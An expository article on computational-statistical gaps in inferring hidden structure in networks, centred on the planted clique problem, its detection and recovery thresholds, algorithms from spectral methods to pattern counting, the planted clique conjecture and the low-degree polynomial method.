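# Computational-statistical gaps in inferring the structure of interacting systems

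## How can data determine a structure that no fast algorithm finds?

A computational-statistical gap is a range of conditions under which data contain enough information to determine a hidden structure, but no known fast algorithm can find it. Such gaps occur in finding communities in networks, clustering noisy points, and many other problems where a large dataset contains a weak pattern. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025), a survey of the field, associates them with high-dimensional data, where the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data. They tend not to appear in the classical setting, where the number of samples grows but the set of unknowns stays fixed.

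The plainest example is a network of n agents, which may be people, companies or computer programs. An observer has a record of which pairs are linked, where a link may mean that the two have exchanged messages. The observer suspects that k of the agents form a group whose members deal with one another more often than chance would explain. The record has one entry for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, but it does not label the group's members.

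### Null and planted networks

"More often than chance" needs a model of chance. The usual one is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, which has n points, called vertices, and an independent coin toss for each pair to decide whether a link joins them. In the simplest version the coin is fair. This model is a null distribution, meaning that its data have no hidden structure. To draw from the matching planted distribution, we start with the same coin tosses, then pick k vertices at random and change the links among them. The change can be drastic, such as adding every missing link among the k vertices to make them a clique, a set in which every pair is linked. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (Wu and Xu, 2018) describes a general version in which pairs inside the group follow one probability distribution and all other pairs follow another. This allows slight changes too, so pairs inside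 the group might be linked with probability 0.6 and all other pairs with probability 0.5.

The observer has two possible tasks. The first, detection, is deciding whether the record came from the planted or the null distribution. A test can err by raising a false alarm on a null network or by missing a planted group. Strong detection requires the sum of these two error probabilities to tend to zero as n grows. Weak detection requires only that the sum stay a fixed margin below 1, the value a coin toss would give.

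Recovery means identifying the members. Exact recovery means classifying every vertex correctly with probability tending to 1. Weak recovery, which Wu and Xu call correlated recovery, requires only doing better than guessing. With two camps of equal size, this means that the fraction of agents misplaced stays clearly below one half. Terminology varies between authors, and *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (2017), a survey of the community problem, confusingly uses "detection" as another name for weak recovery.

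Exact recovery is usually at least as hard as detection, because a recovery algorithm can usually be turned into a detection test. For example, an algorithm that recovers planted cliques can be run on a network of unknown origin. If the k vertices it returns are all linked to one another, the test reports a planted clique, and otherwise it reports none. This works because the links are quick to check and a null network almost never contains a clique of that size by chance. Detection does not guarantee recovery, however. If a group of agents merely has a higher rate of links than the rest, the total number of links in the network may be enough to detect the group but not to identify its members.

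### Two thresholds and three regimes

In a network of a million agents with fair-coin links and a hidden clique of 60, there are about 10²⁷⁸ ways to choose 60 agents. Each set contains 1,770 pairs, so the coin tosses alone link all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁷⁷⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁵³³. The expected number of 60-member cliques created by chance is the product of these figures, about 10⁻²⁵⁵. Near-copies of the planted clique, with one member exchanged for an outsider, are likelier, but their expected number is still only about 10⁻¹⁰. An observer who examined every set of 60 agents would therefore find exactly one clique, the planted one, so the record determines the group.

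No computer will examine 10²⁷⁸ sets. Formally, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Counting the contacts that each pair of agents has in common takes about n³ steps, so it runs in polynomial time. Cleverer versions of the exhaustive search discard most candidate sets early, but the exponent in their running time grows with n, so they don't run in polynomial time. An algorithm may also make random choices, in which case the bound applies to its expected running time.

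Polynomial time is a crude measure of what is practical. The sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of optimisation algorithms, counts as polynomial-time at any fixed setting, but at a moderate setting it would need about a petabyte of memory for only 100 variables, according to an estimate repeated in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026). Conversely, an algorithm that takes longer than polynomial time may still finish quickly on a small network. The advantage of the definition is that it does not change as hardware improves.

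The strength of the signal can mean the size of the group, the excess of links inside it, or the number of observations. Below the information threshold, the task is impossible because no procedure succeeds, whatever its running time. Below the computational threshold, no polynomial-time algorithm is known, or believed, to succeed. Above the computational threshold, the task is easy in the technical sense that some polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even if that algorithm is intricate. The gap is the range between the two thresholds, where the task is possible but hard.

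*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that exhaustive search succeeds once the planted clique has about 2 log₂ n members, while no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques much smaller than √n. With a million agents, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000, so the clique of 60 falls between them. Both thresholds describe behavior as n grows without limit, and they don't determine how long a computer would take on a particular network.

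Some inference problems have no gap between what the data determine and what a fast algorithm can find. Wu and Xu describe one in which n agents are split into two equal camps and the observer has a noisy score for every pair. Each score has variance 1 and mean μ/√n if the two agents are in the same camp, or −μ/√n if they are not. Detection and weak recovery are both impossible when μ is below 1. When μ is above 1, spectral methods, which estimate the camps from the leading eigenvector of the matrix of scores, achieve both in polynomial time, so the statistical and computational thresholds coincide.

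Each task has its own pair of thresholds. When the number of links reveals that a group is present, detection can be easy at signal levels where recovery is still hard. A claim that a problem has a gap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

### Which parts can be proved

Mathematicians can prove that a task is easy by exhibiting an algorithm and analysing it. They can also prove that a task is impossible, and one common method takes only a few lines. Write P for the planted distribution, Q for the null, and L for the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed record under P divided by its probability under Q. Suppose that the average of L² under Q stays below some constant C as n grows. Now take any test at all, and let E be the set of records on which it reports a hidden group. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

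P(E) ≤ √(C · Q(E)).

Here Q(E) is the false-alarm rate and P(E) the rate of correct reports. If the false-alarm rate tends to zero, so does the rate of correct reports, and strong detection fails. The argument does not depend on running time, so it covers every procedure.

Only half of the claim that the middle regime is "possible but hard" has been proved. An analysis of exhaustive search, like the count of cliques above, shows that finding the structure is possible. Proving that it is hard would require ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm. Wein explains that no one expects such a proof soon, because it would also prove that P and NP differ, which is a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. A proposed clique is quick to check, so if P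 equalled NP, a fast algorithm for finding planted cliques would exist.

Researchers rely on indirect evidence. Some of it consists of reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a fast algorithm for a second problem, for which decades of effort have produced none. The second problem is very often planted clique. The rest of the evidence consists of proofs that all algorithms in some restricted class fail. Maleki and colleagues review several such classes and find limits to both kinds of evidence. Reductions depend on the unproven assumption that the second problem is hard, and algorithms outside a restricted class sometimes succeed where all those inside it fail.

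In this literature, the claim that a task is "hard" therefore depends on a conjecture. In *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018), for example, a task counts as hard if a slow algorithm solves it and a conjecture about planted cliques, or about a closely related problem, implies that no fast algorithm does. Such conjectures can be false. A widely used conjecture from 2018 held that, for a broad class of problems, if one restricted class of algorithms, the low-degree polynomials, fails, then all fast algorithms fail. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted a version that also covered slower running times, and Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the polynomial-time version.

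### Typical and worst cases

NP-hardness does not explain these gaps. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, every fast algorithm must fail on some graphs. But those graphs may be highly contrived, and may almost never arise when edges are chosen by coin tosses. The result therefore leaves open how hard the problem is on random graphs, where fast algorithms do find planted cliques that are large enough.

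A problem can be much harder in the worst case than on random inputs. A Hamiltonian path is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP, yet *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) cites algorithms that decide this for an Erdős–Rényi random graph in expected linear time.

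Computational-statistical gaps concern typical-case hardness, also called average-case hardness, which means difficulty on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. This is a stronger property than worst-case hardness, because fast algorithms must fail on typical instances, not just on some instance. So far, nobody has derived it from the assumption that P and NP differ. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) reviews results that partly explain why. The natural proof would turn any algorithm that works on typical instances into one that works on all of them, by making well-chosen queries to it. Under standard assumptions, no such proof can succeed if it treats the algorithm as a black box and fixes all its queries before seeing any answers, but these results do not rule out more elaborate proofs.

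### What the observer knows

The observer in these models knows more than any real analyst does. The observer is given the distribution that generated the data, including the size of the group and the probability of a link inside and outside it, and has only to identify the members.

One part of the assumption, that the group is drawn at random, is technically necessary. If the group were one fixed set, an algorithm that simply printed that set would count as a fast solution. The rest of the assumption strengthens any finding that the problem is hard. Any procedure that works without knowledge of the group's size also works for an observer who knows it, so if no fast procedure works for the informed observer, none works for an uninformed one with the same record. A finding that the problem is easy does not carry over in this way, because an algorithm tuned to known link probabilities may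 fail when those probabilities are guessed wrongly.

The inference from model to world holds when the parameters are unknown, but it does not extend to data of a different kind from the model's. As Maleki and colleagues note, most of the theory assumes independent and homogeneous observations, and real records often violate both assumptions. Outliers and missing entries normally make the structure harder to infer. But a real group may also leave traces that the model omits, such as a shared time of activity, and a problem that is hard from the links alone may become easy with that information.

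### Observers of links and observers of behaviour

So far, the observer has seen links. Wu and Xu state explicitly that their observer has information only about pairs, and none about any individual. A log of who messaged whom is one example. The hidden structure is a pattern in the links, and the observer normally has only one network, so there is no more data to collect once every pair has been recorded.

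A different observer sees only behaviour, meaning what each agent does at a given moment, such as which product it buys, which way it votes or what price it quotes. From the way the agents' behaviour varies together, the observer has to infer an interaction graph, a map of which agents respond directly to which others. Correlation alone is not enough, since two agents may act alike because one responds to the other or because both respond to a third. However, this observer can collect more data by watching for longer. The information threshold is then the number of observations needed to determine the graph, and the computational question is how steeply the running time must rise with n once there are enough observations.

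## How large must a hidden clique be before a fast algorithm finds it?

Planted clique is the most studied problem in which the observer sees only links. Under its null distribution, G(n, 1/2), each pair of n vertices is linked independently with probability 1/2. The planted distribution then adds every missing link among k vertices chosen at random. Since the link probability is fixed, the strength of the signal depends only on k, and both thresholds are clique sizes.

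### Where the planted clique stands out

Coin tosses create some cliques without any planting. Call these natural cliques. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k vertices, and each choice contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of natural cliques with k members is

E(k) = C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2).

Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, simplify this with the standard bound C(n, k) ≤ (en/k)^k, where e ≈ 2.718. It gives

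E(k) ≤ [(en/k) · 2^(−(k−1)/2)]^k.

In the bracket, the factor n raises the expected number of natural cliques and the power of 2 lowers it, and the two balance when k is near 2 log₂ n. If k is (2+δ) log₂ n for some fixed δ above zero, the bracket shrinks at least as fast as n^(−δ/2), and the expected number of natural cliques tends to zero, so a clique of that size is almost certain proof of planting. The planted clique can also be recovered, because above 2 log₂ n it is almost surely the only clique of its size, a known result that *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) uses.

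When the planted clique's size k is below 2 log₂ n, the network also contains natural cliques of the same size. Each clique of size k is equally likely to be the planted one, since each would explain the links equally well. In a network of a million vertices, the expected number of natural cliques with 30 members is about 4 × 10¹⁶, so an observer has no basis for picking out a planted clique of that size. This rules out exact recovery, but it leaves open whether the observer could identify a substantial fraction of the members. Wein notes that the published proof of the lower limit concerns detection and that he knows of none for recovery, although he expects the same threshold to hold.

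### From exhaustive search to eigenvectors

Exhaustive search can detect a hidden clique by checking sets of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices instead of every set of k, because a null network almost never contains a clique even of that size. There are n^O(log n) such sets, where the exponent is at most a constant multiple of log n, so the search takes quasi-polynomial time. This is slower than polynomial time but far faster than trying every subset of the network. Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm conjecture in *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) that, for cliques of some size n^δ with δ below 1/2, every successful algorithm needs an exponent that grows in proportion to log n, so none could be much faster than this search.

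In 1995, Kučera described a very simple method for finding larger cliques, which is to pick the k vertices with the most links. An outsider has about n/2 links, with a standard deviation of √n/2, and a clique member has about k/2 more. Among n vertices, the outsider with the most links will exceed the average by several standard deviations, a number that grows like √(log n). The method therefore needs k to be at least a constant times √(n log n). In a network of a million vertices, a normal approximation gives a minimum of nearly 9,000 members.

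Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998) removed the logarithm in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph* by using all the links together. The links can be recorded in an n × n matrix, with +1 for each linked pair and −1 for each unlinked pair. For a null network the matrix is pure noise, and its largest eigenvalue is close to 2√n. A planted clique adds a k × k block of +1s, which on its own would have an eigenvalue of about k. Once k exceeds √n, the block pushes the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix above the noise level, and the corresponding eigenvector tends to have larger entries for the clique's members. Alon and his co-authors instead used a matrix of 1s and 0s, and took its second eigenvector because the first reflects only the overall density of links. Most vertices with the largest entries in that eigenvector are clique members, and checking their links removes the outsiders,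 which are linked to only about half the clique.

According to Kunisky and Mao, this algorithm recovers cliques of at least 10√n members in about n³ steps. For a million vertices that is 10,000 members, which is no better than the estimate for picking high-degree vertices. Later work reduced the constant. In 2015 Deshpande and Montanari analysed a message-passing algorithm, which repeatedly updates each vertex's estimated chance of membership from the estimates for the other vertices. It recovers cliques of about 0.61√n members, or 607 in a million vertices. It takes roughly n² steps, not much longer than reading the record, which has about n²/2 entries.

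### Trading time for smaller cliques

Suppose we already knew s members of the clique and discarded every vertex not linked to all of them. The rest of the clique would remain, but each vertex outside the clique would remain only with probability 2⁻ˢ. The remaining network would have about n/2ˢ vertices and a clique of almost the original size, so the ratio of the clique size to the square root of the network size would rise by a factor of about 2^(s/2), which is a doubling when s = 2.

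Nobody knows any members at the start, but an algorithm can try every set of s vertices as a seed and run the spectral method on each reduced network. Alon and his co-authors used this approach to extend their result to cliques of ε√n members for any fixed ε, however small. The running time is then a higher power of n. Wein gives it as n^O(log 1/ε), which is polynomial for each fixed ε, but Kunisky and Mao's formula for the original scheme gives about n¹³ steps at ε = 1, or about 10⁷⁸ steps for a million vertices.

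Choosing seeds at random makes the scheme much faster. A random set of s vertices lies inside a clique of ε√n members with probability of order n^(−s/2), so about n^(s/2) attempts are usually enough. If each attempt uses message passing instead of the spectral method, finding a clique of 0.1√n members takes about n⁵ steps, and halving ε again multiplies the running time by about n. But √n is still a barrier for this approach. A clique of n^0.4 members has ε = n^(−0.1), which shrinks as the network grows, so the seeds must grow too. The exponent then grows with log n, and the method takes quasi-polynomial time, like exhaustive search.

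Kunisky and Mao improved these running times in September 2026 by counting patterns. Their method places a small pattern of vertices and edges, such as a tree, on the network in every possible way. For each placement, it multiplies the +1s and −1s of the vertex pairs on which the pattern's edges fall, then it adds up the products. In a null network the products average zero, but a placement entirely inside a planted clique always contributes +1. One pattern gives a weak signal, but the signals from a large family of connected patterns add up faster than the noise, so a larger family can detect a smaller clique.

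The total is hard to compute because the patterns must grow with n, though slowly, and checking every placement of them would take more than polynomial time. Kunisky and Mao use colour-coding, which colours the vertices at random and counts only placements whose vertices all have different colours. An algorithm can build up this count piece by piece if the patterns are close to being trees. Using trees alone gives the same 0.61√n as message passing. Allowing patterns with a limited kind of loop lowers the figure to 0.332√n and takes about n^2.37 steps, whereas the best earlier combination of methods needed n³. The exponent 2.37 is the best known for multiplying two n × n matrices. Many computer scientists believe that the true exponent is 2, in which case the new algorithm would be nearly as fast as message passing while finding cliques little more than half the size. Deshpande and Montanari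 had asked whether 0.61√n was a fundamental limit for algorithms of that speed, and this result suggests that it is not.

For still smaller cliques, Kunisky and Mao combine tree counts with seeds and process all the seeds together by matrix multiplication. At 0.107√n, this lowers the exponent of n in the running time from 4.5 to 3.72. As the clique shrinks further, the saving settles at about 0.8 in the exponent, which for a million vertices means tens of thousands of times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. But each halving of the clique still multiplies the running time by roughly n. The new algorithms find cliques near √n faster, but they don't move the barrier to a smaller power of n.

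### A network of 1,200 and a network of a million

All of these thresholds describe the limit of very large networks. For a particular network we can compute E(k) directly.

| | n = 1,200 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest natural clique | 15 or 16 | 33 |
| 2 log₂ n | 20.5 | 39.9 |
| √n | 35 | 1,000 |
| Expected number of natural cliques of all sizes | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁴⁷ |

A graph with 1,200 vertices has, on average, about 266 natural cliques with 15 members, 0.6 with 16 and 0.0006 with 17, so the largest has 15 or 16 members. With a million vertices, the averages are about 130 cliques with 33 members and 0.0005 with 34, so the largest almost certainly has 33.

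The formula 2 log₂ n overstates both sizes, by about 4 and 7. The reason is the k in the denominator of (en/k), which is there because the same k vertices in a different order are still the same set. Setting the bracket equal to 1 and keeping all its terms gives

k = 2 log₂ n − 2 log₂ k + 2 log₂ e + 1.

The last two terms add about 3.9, but the −2 log₂ k term subtracts 8 when k is 16 and about 10 when k is 33. The equation then gives about 16.3 and 33.6, close to the exact counts. As n grows, the correction becomes negligible relative to 2 log₂ n, but very slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of a logarithm.

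For the smaller network, the region between the thresholds runs from about 17 to about 35 members, but in practice it is no obstacle. A program can list all the cliques by starting from single vertices and adding one vertex at a time, visiting only sets that are cliques. At 100 million cliques a second, it would list 10¹² in about three hours, and planting a clique of up to 35 members barely changes the total. The asymptotic constants are also of little use here, because 0.332√n is less than 12, and no algorithm can pick out a planted clique of 12 members when the coin tosses alone produce hundreds of millions of that size.

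The same program is impractical for the larger network. A machine that handled 10¹⁸ cliques a second would need 10²⁹ seconds, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. There are faster attacks than listing every clique. Suppose the planted clique has 60 members and the limiting threshold for message passing applies. Eight correct seeds would leave about 3,900 outsiders and 52 members, and message passing needs only about 38 members. A program that picks its eight seeds one after another, each linked to all the earlier ones, picks only members of the planted clique with probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, and each attempt takes about 10⁷ steps. The total is a little under 10³³ steps, which is far fewer than 10⁴⁷ but would still take the same machine nearly 20 million years.

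The barrier therefore grows with scale. Going from 1,200 vertices to a million makes the network about 800 times larger but multiplies the number of cliques to list by 10³⁵. The range of affected clique sizes also widens, as √n goes from about twice the size of the largest natural clique to 30 times that size. Testing exhaustive search on a thousand agents would not reveal how much harder it becomes with a million.

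### Local search

Much of the early evidence that small planted cliques are hard to find came from one algorithm, the Metropolis process, which Jerrum studied in 1992. The process keeps a current clique and picks a vertex at random at each step. If the vertex is outside the clique and linked to all its members, the process adds it. If the vertex is already a member, the process removes it with probability e^(−β), where a larger β favors large cliques more strongly. Otherwise the clique stays the same.

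Without the removals, this is a greedy search, and it tends to stall at about log₂ n members, half the size of the largest natural clique. Each new member rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so hardly any are left after log₂ n additions. Jerrum proved that even with occasional removals, the process needs more than polynomial time to get slightly past log₂ n members from at least some starting cliques. Planting a clique of n^a members does not help for any fixed a below 1/2.

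Researchers have often cited this as the first evidence for a barrier at √n. But Jerrum never showed that the process succeeds above √n, and he remarked that failure there would be "a severe indictment" of it as a search method. Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022) proved in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* that it does fail there. For every fixed a below 1, there are starting cliques from which the process takes at least n^Ω(log n) steps, a quasi-polynomial time, to include even a small multiple of log n planted members. They also proved that, for most settings of β, it fails from the empty clique, the natural place to start. Jerrum had suspected this but could not show it. A version that varies β as it runs also fails from some starting points.

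Roughly, the process fails because the first vertices it adds are nearly all outsiders, since even a planted clique of n^0.9 members is a vanishing fraction of a very large network. Each outsider is linked to about half of the planted clique and about half of everyone else, so adding it does not raise the planted members' share of the remaining candidates. The process gets stuck at a clique of about log₂ n vertices, few of them planted, and would have to remove most of those vertices to start again.

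The Metropolis process fails to find a planted clique of n^0.6 members, even though picking the vertices with the most links finds it easily. Because the process fails both where the problem is easy and where it may be hard, we cannot use its failures to locate where the difficulty begins, which greatly weakens the Metropolis result as evidence about √n. The failures also do not extend to all local search, since Kunisky and Mao cite a variant of the process that finds cliques of size a constant times √n in polynomial time.

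### The planted clique conjecture

After three decades without a polynomial-time algorithm for smaller cliques, most researchers assume none exists. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) states the standard form of this conjecture, which is that for any fixed α between 0 and 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a planted clique of n^(1/2−α) members with probability 1/2. The evidence for it includes proofs that restricted classes of algorithm fail, such as low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares relaxations and statistical-query methods.

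Researchers have used many versions of the planted clique conjecture. The versions differ in whether the task is to detect the clique or recover it, whether its size k is fixed, random or chosen by an adversary, and how often an algorithm must succeed to refute the conjecture. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that most of these versions are equivalent. For example, an algorithm that recovered the clique only once in n¹⁰ attempts would refute the conjecture that recovery with probability 1/2 is hard. So would an algorithm that reliably detected cliques much smaller than √n without identifying any of their vertices. Planted clique therefore differs from problems in which detection is easy at signal levels where recovery is hard.

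Detection and recovery still differ slightly. The advantage of a detection test is the probability that it reports a clique in a planted network minus the probability that it reports one in a null network. Counting all the links gives an advantage of order k²/n, because planting adds about k²/4 links to a total whose standard deviation is about n/2.8. With 60 members among a million vertices, planting adds 885 links on average and the standard deviation is roughly 354,000, so the advantage is about 0.001. This is almost worthless in practice, but if the conjecture holds, it is far larger than any polynomial-time algorithm's chance of recovering the clique. Hirahara and Shimizu show that, when k is drawn at random around a known average, beating k²/n by any fixed power of n would refute the conjecture. For a fixed k between n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), they leave the best possible advantage open.

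A conjecture published in 2022 held that no efficient test could have an advantage of even 1/n. Its wording differed only slightly from that of a plausible hardness assumption, but it was false, because counting links gives a larger advantage. The theorems its proposers had derived from it therefore lost their support. Hirahara and Shimizu explain how to repair them with a weaker assumption that follows from the standard conjecture.

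The equivalences also connect the problem with worst-case difficulty. One of the equivalent statements concerns finding a large clique in any incompressible graph, meaning one that no program much shorter than the graph itself could describe. Hirahara and Shimizu regard this as new evidence for the conjecture, because finding large cliques in arbitrary graphs is NP-hard. That NP-hardness result does not by itself prove the conjecture, however, because the equivalence depends on the restriction to incompressible graphs.

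Many results now depend on the conjecture that planted clique is hard. An early example, *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, used it to argue that fast methods need more signal than slow ones to find a direction in which data vary unusually strongly and which involves only a few of the measured variables. Cryptographers are interested in the conjecture for a different reason, which is that a problem that is easy to create and hard to solve can protect a secret.

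Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, built a public-key encryption scheme based partly on this conjecture. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching secret can decrypt it. The scheme uses a random graph with a planted clique to determine which variables appear in which equations of a large linear system. An outsider should be unable to distinguish the resulting pattern from one made without a planted clique, while the hidden structure lets the holder of the secret decrypt messages.

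The scheme needs a stronger assumption than the standard conjecture, namely that planted clique resists even algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time, though still much less than exhaustive search. It also assumes that sparse linear equations with some corrupted answers are hard to distinguish from equations with random answers. Neither assumption is known to yield public-key encryption on its own, and Ghosal and his co-authors leave open whether planted clique could. They also cite an earlier scheme, inspired by cliques in a modified random graph, whose secret key a later attack recovered in polynomial time, so security does not carry over automatically to similar problems.

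## How does the low-degree polynomial method predict hardness?

Low-degree polynomials are one of the restricted classes of algorithm that fail on small planted cliques, and researchers now use them widely to predict where other problems become hard. Each polynomial is a weighted sum of products of data entries. Its degree is the largest number of entries in any one product. Researchers look for the smallest degree at which some polynomial solves a problem, and treat that degree as a stand-in for the running time needed to solve it.

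### Counting links and triangles

The variable Y_ij is 1 if vertices i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. The number of links is the sum of Y_ij over all pairs of vertices, which is a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles is the sum of Y_ij·Y_jk·Y_ik over all sets of three vertices, which has degree 3. The number of copies of any pattern with d links is likewise a polynomial of degree d. An observer can turn each count into a test by reporting a hidden clique whenever the count exceeds a chosen cut-off.

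In Wein's definition, a polynomial strongly separates the planted and null distributions if the gap between its averages under the two distributions becomes arbitrarily large, as n grows, relative to its standard deviation under either one. A cut-off halfway between the averages then gives strong detection. For weak separation, the gap only has to stay above some fixed fraction of the standard deviation.

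A plain triangle count adds little information beyond the link count. Each pair of vertices belongs to n−2 possible triangles, so a chance surplus of links produces a surplus of triangles, and this accounts for most of the variation in the triangle count. Signed counts like those Kunisky and Mao use, with +1 for a link and −1 for no link, remove this overlap, so the signed triangle count is uncorrelated with the number of links in a null network.

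### The low-degree advantage

Let P be the planted distribution and Q the null. The low-degree advantage is

Adv(D) = max E_P[f] / √(E_Q[f²]),

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q, and the maximum is over all polynomials f of degree at most D. The constant polynomial f = 1 gives a ratio of 1, so the advantage is never smaller than that. If we consider only polynomials that average zero under Q, the denominator is the standard deviation of f in a null network. The ratio is then the number of null standard deviations by which planting shifts the average of f, and the largest possible shift is √(Adv(D)² − 1).

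The maximum has an exact formula in terms of the likelihood ratio L of P to Q. Since E_P[f] = E_Q[L·f] for every f, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the best choice of f is L itself when the degree is unlimited. The advantage is then √(E_Q[L²]). If E_Q[L²] stays bounded, no procedure can achieve strong detection.

To see what a limit on the degree does, we can split L into pieces. For each set S of pairs, let χ_S be the product of the ±1 entries for the pairs in S. Under Q the entries are independent fair coin tosses, so the products for different sets are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. Any function of the network is a weighted sum of these products. In L, the weight of χ_S is E_P[χ_S], its average in a planted network. A polynomial of degree D can use only sets of at most D pairs, and if its weights are f_S, then

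E_P[f] = Σ f_S · E_P[χ_S] and E_Q[f²] = Σ f_S².

The ratio is largest when each weight f_S is proportional to E_P[χ_S]. The best polynomial is therefore L with every product of more than D entries deleted, and the advantage is the size of this truncated likelihood ratio:

Adv(D)² = Σ (E_P[χ_S])², summed over all sets S of at most D pairs.

If Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates P from Q. If Adv(D) tends to 1, no such polynomial separates them even weakly.

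The converse can fail, because a rare event can inflate the advantage. Suppose that planted networks looked exactly like null ones, except that a fraction 1/√n of them had every link. The average link count would then exceed its null value by about 0.7√n standard deviations. The advantage would grow without limit, although an observer could detect only the complete networks. Proofs for problems with this difficulty first exclude the rare event from the planted distribution and then bound the advantage for what remains.

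A bounded advantage also doesn't rule out every polynomial test. It rules out tests that work because their averages under the two distributions are far apart relative to their spread, but a polynomial that occasionally takes enormous values could have a huge spread and still fall on the correct side of a cut-off almost every time. Wein lists this as an open problem, but knows of no natural example in which such a test does better.

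### The planted clique calculation

For planted clique, the calculation is simplest if each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, so that the clique has about k members. Take a set S of pairs that touches v vertices in total. If all v vertices are in the clique, every pair in S is linked and the product χ_S is 1. If any of them is outside, at least one pair in S keeps its original coin toss, and the product averages zero. Therefore

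E_P[χ_S] = (k/n)^v,

and S contributes (k/n)^(2v) to the squared advantage. The contribution depends only on the number of vertices, however many links S contains.

There are at most n^v ways to place a given pattern of v vertices on the network. Together, its placements contribute at most

n^v · (k/n)^(2v) = (k²/n)^v.

This expression gives the threshold at √n. If k = n^a with a below 1/2, then k²/n tends to zero, and so does the contribution of every pattern. If a is above 1/2, the contributions grow without limit, and even a single link is enough.

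A single link has about n²/2 placements, which together contribute (k²/n)²/2. The square root of this, 0.71·k²/n, is the number of standard deviations by which the clique should shift the link count. A direct count agrees, since the clique adds about k²/4 links and the standard deviation is about n/2.8. A triangle has about n³/6 placements, so the clique shifts the signed triangle count by 0.41·(k²/n)^1.5 standard deviations. In a network of a million vertices, the shifts are as follows.

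| Clique size k | k²/n | Shift in link count | Shift in signed triangle count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.00009 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 18 | 51 |

Triangles give a stronger signal than links for large cliques, but a much weaker one for small cliques. Combining many patterns does little to help detect a clique of 60 members. Such a clique shifts the link count by 0.0025 standard deviations, and it shifts the best polynomial of degree 10 by barely more.

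At much higher degrees the bound fails because there are about 2^(v²/2) ways to draw links among v labelled vertices, and for large v this number grows faster than (k²/n)^v shrinks. For the clique of 60, the total contribution of all patterns with v vertices falls until v is about 12, then rises, and passes 1 at about 25 vertices. A typical pattern of that size has about 150 links. In general, the crossover comes at some multiple of log n vertices, and so at a degree of order (log n)².

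Hopkins set out the calculation in his 2018 thesis. Wein reports that, with later improvements, it rules out even weak separation up to nearly this degree. The bound cannot go much higher, because exhaustive search looks for a clique of about 2 log₂ n vertices, and multiplying together all the links in such a clique gives a polynomial of degree about 2(log₂ n)².

The number of patterns also explains the constant in the message-passing threshold of 0.61√n. There are v^(v−2) trees on v labelled vertices, so trees of that size have roughly (e·n)^v placements, where e ≈ 2.718, and contribute roughly (e·k²/n)^v. This grows with v when k exceeds √(n/e), which is about 0.61√n. Kunisky and Mao reach smaller cliques by adding patterns with loops, which grow in number faster than trees do.

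*Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022) applies the same formula to a variant of the standard problem in which an adversary controls part of the network. The proof also consists largely of counting the placements of each pattern.

### From degree to running time

A polynomial of fixed degree D has at most about n^(2D) products, so it takes polynomial time to evaluate if its weights are easy to compute. When the degree grows with n, evaluating the products one by one soon becomes impractical. A network of 1,000 vertices has about 500,000 pairs, so a polynomial of degree 3 can have 2 × 10¹⁶ products, and one of degree 7 can have 10³⁶.

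Predicting hardness relies on the converse working assumption that if some polynomial-time algorithm solves a natural inference problem, then so does some polynomial whose degree is a constant multiple of log n.

The spectral method shows where the logarithm comes from. Dividing the matrix of ±1 entries by 2√n gives a matrix M whose eigenvalues, for a null network, lie almost exactly between −1 and 1. In a network of a million vertices, a clique of 2,000 raises one eigenvalue to about 1.25. The largest eigenvalue is not a polynomial in the entries of M, but the sum of the 2p-th powers of all the eigenvalues is a polynomial, because it equals the trace of M^(2p), the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Each term in this trace is a product of 2p entries of M, so the polynomial has degree 2p.

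In a null network the sum is at most about n, since each of the n eigenvalues contributes at most about 1. In the planted network it is at least 1.25^(2p), which passes a million when 2p = 62. In general, an eigenvalue of 1+ε stands out once 2p exceeds log n / log(1+ε), so the necessary degree is a multiple of log n. This particular polynomial has a huge number of terms but is fast to evaluate, because computing M⁶² takes only about ten matrix multiplications.

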